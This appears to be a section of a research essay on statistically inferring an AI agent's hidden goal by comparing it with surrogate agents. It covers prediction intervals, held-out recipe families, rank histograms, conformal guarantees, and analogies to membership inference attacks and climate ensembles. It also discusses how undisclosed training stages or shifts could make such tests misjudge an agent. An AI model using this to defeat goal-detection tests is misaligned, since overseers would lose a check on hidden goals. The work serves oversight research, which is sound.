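$$n = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{rec}}^2}}$$

The formula gives about 4.5 seeds for the variances in the example and a search of 200 trials, the most that Bouthillier and colleagues allowed. If the tester can take settings from published work and the setup takes no more compute than one run, the formula gives less than one, and two seeds per recipe are enough to separate the variances.

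### Bounded, clustered or heavy-tailed behavior

The interval in the example runs from 0.17 to 1.33, but the share of trials in which an agent goes left cannot exceed 1. The tester can avoid this by converting each share $p$ to $\log(p/(1-p))$, as in the privacy attack, computing the interval on that scale, and converting it back, which gives an interval from about 0.11 to 0.99. This fails for a surrogate that always or never goes left, because the logarithm is then infinite. In that case, the tester can model the number of left turns with a binomial distribution.

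The interval also assumes that recipe effects follow a normal distribution. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* emphasizes that this assumption always matters for predictions. Mátrai and colleagues found that average coverage hardly changed when they drew the true effects from skewed or two-peaked distributions. But a tester needs the probability of one particular behavior, which depends heavily on the distribution's shape.

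Suppose half the surrogates go left in about 10% of trials and the other half in about 90%. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation peaks at 50%, where there are no surrogates, and makes a result there about 1.6 times as likely as one at 90%. A mixture of two narrow curves fits much better. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's divided maze agents would need a mixture model like this. The tester could record what share of each recipe's seeds falls into each group and then estimate how that share varies between recipes.

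Higgins and colleagues mention the t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, for modeling occasional extreme behavior. Four scale units from the center, a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom has about 50 times the density of a normal curve. An agent's unusual behavior would then be much weaker evidence against its true goal. The tester could also reserve a small probability for rare seed outcomes that no surrogate showed. If 2% of agents with either goal could behave in any way, and the rest follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, a single result can never favor one goal by more than about 400 to 1.

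A tester can't tell from a few recipes which distribution shape is right. Higgins and colleagues reanalyzed 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks, using Bayesian statistics, which combines the data with prior assumptions about the unknown quantities. With a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for a new study ran from −0.12 to 0.84. Switching to a t-distribution, which has heavier tails, widened it to −0.16 to 0.89. Keeping the normal distribution but changing the prior for the between-study variance had a larger effect, narrowing the interval to −0.01 to 0.73. With 14 or fewer recipes, a tester should check whether the verdict holds under several reasonable distributions and priors.

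### Using what the agent already does

The tester usually knows something about the agent's behavior, such as its score on ordinary levels or how fast it finishes them. Recipes whose surrogates behave very differently are less likely to be the agent's. If $K$ is the known behavior, the tester can give recipe $i$ a weight $w_i$ in proportion to how often its surrogates show $K$. The prediction for goal $R$ is then

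$$p(B \mid K, R) = \sum_{i} w_i\, p(B \mid i, R), \qquad w_i \propto p(K \mid i, R)$$

with weights that add up to 1. The formula assumes that seeds of one recipe which differ in $K$ don't differ systematically in $B$. A simpler version discards every recipe whose surrogates fall outside a chosen tolerance and weights the rest equally. If surrogates with one goal match the agent more often than surrogates with the other, that is itself evidence about the goal. The tester should include it in the verdict, because making the weights add up to 1 for each goal removes it.

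Suppose the agent does well on ordinary levels, but surrogates from the recipe that averaged 0.55 do badly there, so the tester discards that recipe. The total standard deviation falls from 0.16 to 0.11, but the prediction interval only shrinks from ± 0.58 to ± 0.55, because three recipes are even weaker evidence about recipes in general than four. To compensate, the tester would have to draw new recipes until enough of them match the agent on ordinary levels.

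Matching recipes on a known behavior reduces the spread in the tested behavior only as far as the first predicts the second. If the two are jointly normal across recipes with correlation $\rho$, an exact match reduces the between-recipe standard deviation of the tested behavior to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times its original value. This leaves 44% of the standard deviation at a correlation of 0.9, 87% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.2.

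Such correlations can be low. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares 50 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary photos and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A classifier's rank on ordinary photos did not reliably predict its rank on any type of corrupted photo. The rank correlation between accuracy on ordinary photos and accuracy on photos of familiar objects in unusual settings was 0.22, and it was 0.47 across 30 fine-tuning runs of a larger model.

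In a medical example, the same study fine-tuned a model ten times to detect eye disease in retinal images. Two of the models gave nearly equally reliable probabilities for images from the four camera types used in training, but their reliability differed markedly for images from a fifth type. Matching the models on the first four types, however closely, would not have revealed this difference.

These correlations are across seeds, and they may be higher across recipes. The paper cites earlier work in which larger models and more data improved accuracy on both ordinary and unusual photos. Performance on ordinary inputs can therefore help rule out recipes that produce surrogates much weaker or stronger than the agent. It helps little in choosing among surrogates that perform about as well as the agent.

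A control task close to the test should help more. For example, some recipes might make agents prefer the left path whatever their goal. The tester could let the agent choose between two paths that are equally good under both goals, and give more weight to surrogates that show the same preference as the agent. This would make it easier to separate the recipe's influence from the goal's in the test itself.

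### Choosing between two tests

In an ideal test, results differ much more between agents with different goals than between agents with the same goal. The two invented tests below show how a tester who considers only variation between seeds can choose the worse test.

| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the goals' averages | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Standard deviation between seeds | 0.05 | 0.06 |
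| Standard deviation between recipes | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| Gap divided by seed deviation | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Gap divided by total deviation | 1.3 | 1.8 |

X looks twice as good as Y when only the spread from seeds is counted, but Y is better on the total spread because recipes hardly affect it. If the tester assigns each agent to the goal with the nearer average, and behavior follows normal distributions, the estimate from seeds alone is that X would misjudge about 2% of agents, while the true share would be 26%. For Y, the estimate is 16% and the true share is 19%, so seeds alone give a more accurate estimate of Y's error rate than of X's.

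Running both tests would be better than running either alone. If their errors are independent, the combined separation is 2.2 standard deviations, and the tester would misjudge about 14% of agents. A good control task could also make X usable. If it predicts the recipe's effect on X with a correlation of 0.9, the between-recipe deviation drops from 0.15 to 0.065 and the separation rises to 2.4, compared with 2.2 for the two tests combined.

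Measuring these deviations for many tests takes a lot of training. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run as a low-compute measure of noise in large language models. That could help a tester drop the noisiest tests early. But it would not measure the between-recipe deviation of 0.15 that makes X a poor choice, so a tester would still need surrogates from several recipes for every remaining test.

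A tester who tries dozens of tests on the same surrogates will also tend to choose one whose deviations came out small by luck. The risk is serious with only four recipes per goal, because the estimated between-recipe deviation can easily be half or twice the true one. The tester can avoid this by choosing the test with one set of recipes and estimating the final spread with another.

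## Checking whether the spread covers an unfamiliar agent

An estimated spread is a guess until someone tests it on agents that weren't used to estimate it. The agent under test can't be used for this, because nobody knows its goal, but surrogates can. The tester holds out some surrogates, predicts their behavior from the others, and counts how often the predictions are right. Privacy researchers and climate scientists face the same problem, and their experience gives some idea of what such a check can catch.

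### Leaving out a whole family

The left-out surrogates should differ from the rest as much as the real agent might. Leaving out one seed of a recipe shows only whether the ensemble predicts more seeds of that recipe. A stricter check leaves out a recipe family, meaning all the recipes that share a basic design, a code base or a pretrained model:

1. Sort the recipes into families.
2. Set one family aside and use the others to predict how an agent with a given goal will behave.
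3. Record what share of the left-out agents with that goal fall inside the predicted range, and which goal the tester would have assigned to each.
4. Repeat for every family and average the results, counting each family once.

The tester also has to redo every choice that depended on the surrogates, such as which test to use, without the left-out family. Otherwise that family will have influenced the prediction.

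The same left-out agents can test all four kinds of ensemble. A seed ensemble trains one of the remaining recipes with many seeds. A hyperparameter ensemble keeps that recipe's architecture and draws new settings for each run. An architecture ensemble uses a different architecture for each run, with the usual settings for that architecture. A mixed ensemble varies everything, including data and training history. All four should get the same number of runs, so that none does better because it is larger. Seed and hyperparameter ensembles need several trials with different starting recipes, because some recipes produce much more varied agents than others.

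In the invented example with four recipes, the recipes' average shares of left turns were 0.90, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds. Each recipe counts as a family here. A 95% range from five seeds of one recipe extends about 0.15 either side of its average, and on average it would contain only about 36% of agents from the other three recipes. A range from the 0.85 recipe would contain 50% of them, and a range from the 0.55 recipe would contain 17%.

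When the random-effects model is fitted to three of the four recipes at a time, its prediction interval contains the left-out recipe's average in all four cases. But the intervals extend 0.55 to 0.96 on either side of their centers, and the behavior can only lie between 0 and 1, so they rule out little or nothing. Coverage therefore means little unless the tester also reports the width of the intervals.

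Four successes out of four are also weak evidence. Even if the four trials were independent, the tester could be 95% confident only that the true coverage is above 47%. To show with the same confidence that coverage is at least 95%, the tester would need to test 59 left-out families without a miss.

### Rank histograms

Weather forecasters use a rank histogram to see how an ensemble fails. For each forecast, they count how many of the ensemble's $M$ members predicted a value below the real outcome, then plot how often each count from 0 to $M$ occurs. *GenCast* (2023), which introduces a machine-learning weather model, explains that if the real outcome and the members are exchangeable, all $M+1$ counts are equally likely, so the histogram should be flat.

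A U-shaped rank histogram means the outcome lands too often at the edges of the ensemble's range or outside it, so the ensemble is too narrow. A dome means the ensemble is too wide, and a slope suggests it is biased in one direction. For a test of goals, the outcome is the behavior of a left-out surrogate. An agent exchangeable with 19 surrogates would fall outside their range 10% of the time. If the 19 differ only in seed, with a standard deviation of 5 points, while agents from all recipes have a standard deviation of 15.8 points around the same center, an agent drawn from all recipes would fall outside the range about 56% of the time.

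A mixed ensemble can produce a U shape even if the tester has drawn its recipes well. Suppose it contains 20 surrogates, five from each of four recipes, and recipes affect behavior far more than seeds do. The surrogates then form four clumps, and an agent from a fifth recipe falls above or below all of them about two times in five. If all 20 surrogates were exchangeable with the agent, it would fall outside their range only two times in 21. To avoid this, the tester can use one surrogate per recipe for the histogram.

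With ten left-out families and 20 positions, at least half the positions stay empty, so it makes sense to merge the positions into a few broad bins. Adding more tests doesn't fully solve the problem, because a family that ranks high on one test will often rank high on similar ones. Climate researchers compare thousands of map squares, but neighboring squares are so alike that the full set may amount to only about ten independent observations.

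A flat histogram doesn't prove that an ensemble is good either. If an ensemble is too narrow on some tests and too wide on others, the U shape from the first group and the dome from the second can roughly cancel. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) argues that neither rank histograms nor comparisons of an ensemble's spread with its error are enough to establish reliability. It also notes that when forecasters use the share of members predicting an event as its probability, a small ensemble can look overconfident even if its members are consistent with reality.

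### Widening a narrow range

If the range is too narrow, the tester can multiply it by a factor fitted on left-out families:

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\frac{B_i-\hat\mu_{-i}}{\hat\sigma_{-i}}\right)^2}$$

Here $B_i$ is the behavior of an agent from family $i$, and $\hat\mu_{-i}$ and $\hat\sigma_{-i}$ are the average and standard deviation predicted from the other families. $\lambda$ is close to 1 if the predicted spread is right and about 3.2 if the predicted spread is 5 points but the actual spread is 15.8. If behavior is normally distributed, the relative error of $\lambda$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{2K}$, or 22% for ten families. One very unusual family can dominate the sum, because the formula squares each prediction error.

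Using a single factor for all tests is risky because average coverage can look right even when coverage on each test is off. In the earlier comparison of two invented tests, the total standard deviation was 3.2 times the seed deviation on test X but only 1.1 times on test Y. Fitting one factor to both gives about 2.4. The 95% range would then contain 86% of agents on X and nearly 100% on Y, where it would be twice as wide as necessary. The average is 93%, close to the intended 95%.

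Weather forecasters have the same difficulty, but with locations instead of tests. *Xaurora* (2026), which presents another machine-learning weather model, therefore groups map points by their predicted spread and compares spread with error within each of 14 groups. With enough families, a tester could likewise fit a factor for each group of tests with similar predicted spreads, and should then check the result on families not used in the fitting.

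### What extra width costs

Wider ranges are more likely to cover an unfamiliar agent, but they also make the ranges for two goals overlap more. In the first section's example, agents with goal A go left 80% of the time on average, and agents with goal B 60%. With the full standard deviation of 15.8 points, both 95% ranges include 49% to 91%. About 73% of agents with goal A fall in that overlap, so a tester who names a goal only when the behavior is outside the other goal's range would leave them undecided. If the tester doubled the ranges, almost every agent would be left undecided.

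Widening the spread also weakens the evidence. When the agent's recipe is known, a result of 66% favors goal B by 24 to 1, but if a tester doubles the seed deviation to be safe, the same result favors B by only 2.2 to 1.

An ensemble that is too narrow is usually worse than one that is too wide, though. One way to score both mistakes is to record the natural logarithm of the probability density that the ensemble gave to each left-out agent's behavior. For normal distributions with the right center, a standard deviation three times too small lowers this score by 2.9 per agent on average, and one three times too large lowers it by 0.65. If two kinds of ensemble both cover the left-out families, the tester should prefer the narrower one.

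### Conformal prediction and the 19-family limit

The random-effects interval assumes normal distributions, and the widening factor doesn't guarantee coverage. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage without assuming normal distributions, but it needs many families.

Suppose the tester has one surrogate from each of 19 families and scores each by how far its behavior lies from a prediction the tester made without using those families. If the real agent is exchangeable with the surrogates, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. A range that extends as far as the largest surrogate score therefore contains the agent's behavior at least 95% of the time. With 18 families, the same method guarantees only 18/19, or 94.7%, and the data don't show how much wider the range would have to be to reach 95%.

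More seeds don't help, as the version for grouped data makes clear. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, take schoolchildren in classrooms as an example and ask for a range that covers a child from a new classroom. They require what they call hierarchical exchangeability: the groups are exchangeable with each other, and so are the observations within each group. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, their method sets the largest acceptable score at

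$$T = Q_{1-\alpha}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k}\frac{1}{(K+1)N_k}\,\delta_{s_{k,i}}+\frac{1}{K+1}\,\delta_{+\infty}\right)$$

where $s_{k,i}$ is the score of seed $i$ in family $k$, $N_k$ is that family's number of seeds, $\delta$ puts the given weight on a score, and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the score below which a share $1-\alpha$ of the total weight lies. Each family has a weight of $1/(K+1)$, which its seeds divide among themselves. The last $1/(K+1)$ belongs to the agent's own family, whose scores are unknown and might be arbitrarily large. The threshold is finite only if the known families hold enough of the weight:

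$$\frac{K}{K+1}\ge 1-\alpha$$

A 95% coverage guarantee requires at least 19 families, whether each has one seed or a thousand. Four families support a guarantee of at most 80%, nine support 90%, and 99 are needed for 99%.

Families that the tester used to make the prediction don't count toward the 19. The tester can use every family for both purposes by leaving them out one at a time, but this weakens the guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that a leave-one-out method set to $1-\alpha$ guarantees only $1-2\alpha$ coverage, though it usually achieves about $1-\alpha$ in practice. To guarantee 95% coverage, the tester would have to set the method to 97.5%, which by the same arithmetic requires 39 families.

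*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) describes an older method, the "double conformal" range, that needs even more groups. It first finds a range within each group, then combines the groups' upper and lower limits. At 95%, both ends of the resulting range are finite only with 79 or more groups.

Lee and colleagues compared several methods on simulated data with a target of 80%. They used half the groups to fit a prediction and the other half to set the threshold. The table shows coverage and the average width of the range.

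| Method | 20 groups of 2 | Width | 100 groups of 5 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal | 85.5% | 5.4 | 81.3% | 3.8 |
| Same, with no weight kept for the new group | 76.6% | 4.4 | 79.5% | 3.7 |
| One random observation per group | 81.8% | 4.8 | 80.5% | 3.9 |
| Double conformal | 89.4% | 5.7 | 96.3% | 6.3 |

With few groups, the hierarchical method overshot its coverage target, and its ranges were 41% wider than with many groups, partly because there was less data for the prediction. Giving the new group no weight always produces a finite range, but with four families and a 95% target it lowers the guarantee to 76%. Using one observation per group gave the right coverage on average, but the range varied a lot between random selections. A tester can therefore get the guarantee from 19 families with one seed each, and extra seeds only make the range steadier.

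The tester may already have seen a little of the agent's behavior. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a new group with a few known observations, using some of them to adjust the prediction. If each agent is a group and its levels are the observations, the method could predict an agent's behavior in further levels from its behavior in the first few. But the levels must all be of the same kind, so ordinary levels, where both goals call for the same actions, can't replace levels where the goals conflict. Ordinary levels can still contribute, because the method allows a prediction to depend on features of the whole group, such as an agent's usual score.

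The guarantee holds on average over all the agents and families that the tester might have drawn, not for each type of agent. If large agents are rare enough, a 95% range could contain every small agent and miss half of the large ones. The guarantee also requires exchangeability, so it no longer holds if the agent is much larger than every surrogate.

### What wrong guesses cost in privacy attacks

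Several privacy experiments deliberately trained shadow models differently from the target model, then measured how many training records the attack still detected. They did not measure coverage, but a large drop in detected records suggests that the shadow models no longer behave like the target.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* varied the attacker's guesses about the target's training one at a time, using small photos and holding false alarms at 0.1%. Guessing the wrong optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight updates) made hardly any difference, and neither did guessing a slightly narrower or wider network of the same type. A wrong guess about data augmentation (how the developer cropped, shifted or flipped the training images) lowered the detection rate most. Part of that drop may not come from how the shadow models were trained, because the attacker also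 used the guess to choose which altered copies of an image to show the target. Training shadow models on entirely different photos from the same source did not lower the detection rate, but using photos from another source did.

Wrong guesses weakened the attack much more in a study of fine-tuned image classifiers. Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, assumed that the attacker doesn't know the target's learning rate and batch size. When the shadow models were tuned for accuracy, as the target's owner presumably tuned the target, the attack detected on average only 25% as many records at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% as an attack with the true settings.

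They then tried another approach:

1. Tune on several random samples of data to get a list of candidate settings.
2. Train shadow models with each candidate.
3. Compare the distribution of their losses with the target's losses on the same data.
4. Use the candidate with the closest match for all the remaining shadow models.

With this method the attack was almost as strong as with the true settings, and about 16 candidates were enough. The result may not carry over to a tester who wants to match surrogates to an agent's known behavior. The attacker matches on the same kind of measurement that the attack uses, but the tester has to match on ordinary behavior and then predict behavior where the goals conflict.

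Matching did not make up for a wrong architecture, and both versions of the attack lost nearly 93% of their detections. The loss was small in the earlier experiment with similar ResNets. Pradhan and colleagues mainly used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which have much less in common. In the architecture experiments they also retrained only the last layer, so a wrong architecture meant wrong pretrained weights in every other layer. The large losses in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* likewise came from mismatches between plain convolutional networks and Wide ResNets, both trained from scratch.

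Language models show a similar pattern. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) attacked a fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The attack ranked a random training text above a random other text 77% of the time when the comparison model was a Pythia model half the size, and 67% of the time when it was GPT-J, which has a different design. Guessing would give 50%. The strongest attacks require training many comparison models with the target's architecture and training setup. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) notes that researchers often consider training even one such model too expensive at today's sizes.

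Even a correct recipe doesn't guarantee accurate extreme probabilities. For each setup, Jebreel, Sánchez and their coauthors trained 256 shadow models with the same architecture and settings, differing only in their seeds and in which half of the data they were trained on. They treated each model in turn as the target and set the threshold from the other 255, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.001%. On small photos, with standard measures against overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033%, 33 times the intended rate, with a standard deviation of 0.466% between targets. A few targets with very high rates probably account for most of the excess. A tester should therefore distrust odds of thousands to one, even when the 95% ranges are accurate.

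### Climate models and the real climate

Climate scientists can use a stricter check, because they can compare their simulations with the actual climate. They build three kinds of ensemble, similar to those a tester might build. One runs a single model from slightly different starting conditions, much like changing the seed. Another varies a model's internal parameters, such as how readily clouds form, much like changing hyperparameters. The third, a multi-model ensemble, collects models from research centers around the world, which differ in structure as architectures do.

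In the early 2010s, researchers compared rank histograms for several of these ensembles, using observations of nine quantities such as temperature, rainfall and air pressure. Multi-model ensembles, including one with 28 models, had slightly domed histograms that were consistent with being flat. Most ensembles that varied the parameters of one model had clearly U-shaped histograms, and over large areas their members were all too high or all too low. For several quantities, their members were about as far from the observations as those of the multi-model ensembles but much closer to each other.

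The researchers suggest that some of these ensembles were too narrow because nobody had varied the parameters that control the movement of air. A hyperparameter ensemble can also be too narrow if none of the settings it varies affects the behavior in question. An eight-member ensemble that swapped whole components of one model, such as its treatment of clouds, passed the test, but perhaps only because the test is unlikely to detect a problem in so small an ensemble.

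The success of the multi-model ensembles also calls for some caution. Modelers adjust their models to match present-day observations, so agreement with those observations is less impressive, and a good match today doesn't guarantee good forecasts. Using several models is still well-established practice, as *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, 2026) points out. CMIP is the international project that collects the model runs.

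Researchers need many runs of each model to separate chance from differences between models. *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (Lehner, Deser and colleagues, 2020) used several large ensembles, each of which varied only the starting conditions of one model. Earlier methods had few runs per model, so they had to make assumptions about chance variation. The paper also found that the newer CMIP6 models often differed more from each other than the CMIP5 models did, partly because they warmed more on average. A spread that fits one generation of models can therefore be too narrow for the next, and the same could happen with AI agents.

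Climate models from different centers are not fully independent. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by their simulated temperature and rainfall patterns and found strong similarities between models from the same institution, between successive versions of a model, and between models that share an atmosphere component. A later analysis, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, concludes that the new models depended on each other and on the previous generation.

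This makes it harder to test a finding on new models. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) warns that a new generation may not provide an independent check if modelers reused much of the old code. Testing on a held-out family of agents has the same weakness if close relatives stay in the ensemble. These relatives may be hard to spot, since language models from different companies can share many of their errors. If 20 supposed families are four near-copies of each of five designs, the tester has only five families, and the highest possible conformal guarantee drops from 95% to 83%.

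Climate statisticians have also worked out what it takes to treat the real climate as one more ensemble member. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) treats the models as exchangeable with each other but allows for an error that they all share. *Coexchangeable process modelling for uncertainty quantification in joint climate reconstruction* (2021) uses a similar idea:

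$$X^i = M + R^i, \qquad X^* = A\,M + U$$

Here $X^i$ is the output of model $i$, $M$ is what all the models have in common, and $R^i$ is model $i$'s deviation from $M$. The real climate is $X^*$, $A$ is a known matrix that converts model output into real quantities, and $U$ is the discrepancy between the models as a group and reality. The real climate has to be related to every model in the same way, but it needn't resemble any of them.

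If $A$ changes nothing and $U$ varies just like the individual deviations, the real climate behaves like one more model, and the ensemble has the right spread. Otherwise the size of $U$ has to be estimated from other evidence, because comparing models with each other shows only how much the $R^i$ vary. Climate scientists can estimate it from past observations. For a tester, the only equivalent is a set of agents that real developers built and whose goals are already known. Those would make better left-out agents than any of the tester's own surrogates.

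### Differences that every surrogate lacks

The agent may differ from all the surrogates in the same way. It may be far larger, or its developers may have added a training stage they never disclosed. Leaving out families can't reveal the effect of such a difference, because the left-out surrogates don't have the larger size or the extra stage either.

Suppose an undisclosed stage makes agents with either goal go left 20 percentage points less often. Agents with goal A now average 60%, the average the tester expects for goal B. The tester's 95% range for goal A would contain only about 76% of these agents, although every check on surrogates would still show 95%. If the tester assigns each agent to the goal whose expected average is nearer, about 74% of agents with goal A get the wrong label.

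For scale, the tester can leave out the largest surrogates and predict their behavior from the smaller ones. If these predictions fail, predictions for an even larger agent deserve little trust. Even if they succeed, the trend may still change beyond the largest surrogate, since the errors of small language models had little in common with those of high-end ones. For hidden training, the tester can add a plausible stage to some surrogates, such as safety training or fine-tuning on another task, and predict their behavior from the surrogates without it. This measures only the effect of stages the tester thought of.

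The tester can also calculate how large a shared shift would overturn the verdict. In the example, the agent's 66% is only 4 points below the midpoint between the two goals. If an unknown stage lowered every agent's share by that much, the result would favor neither goal.
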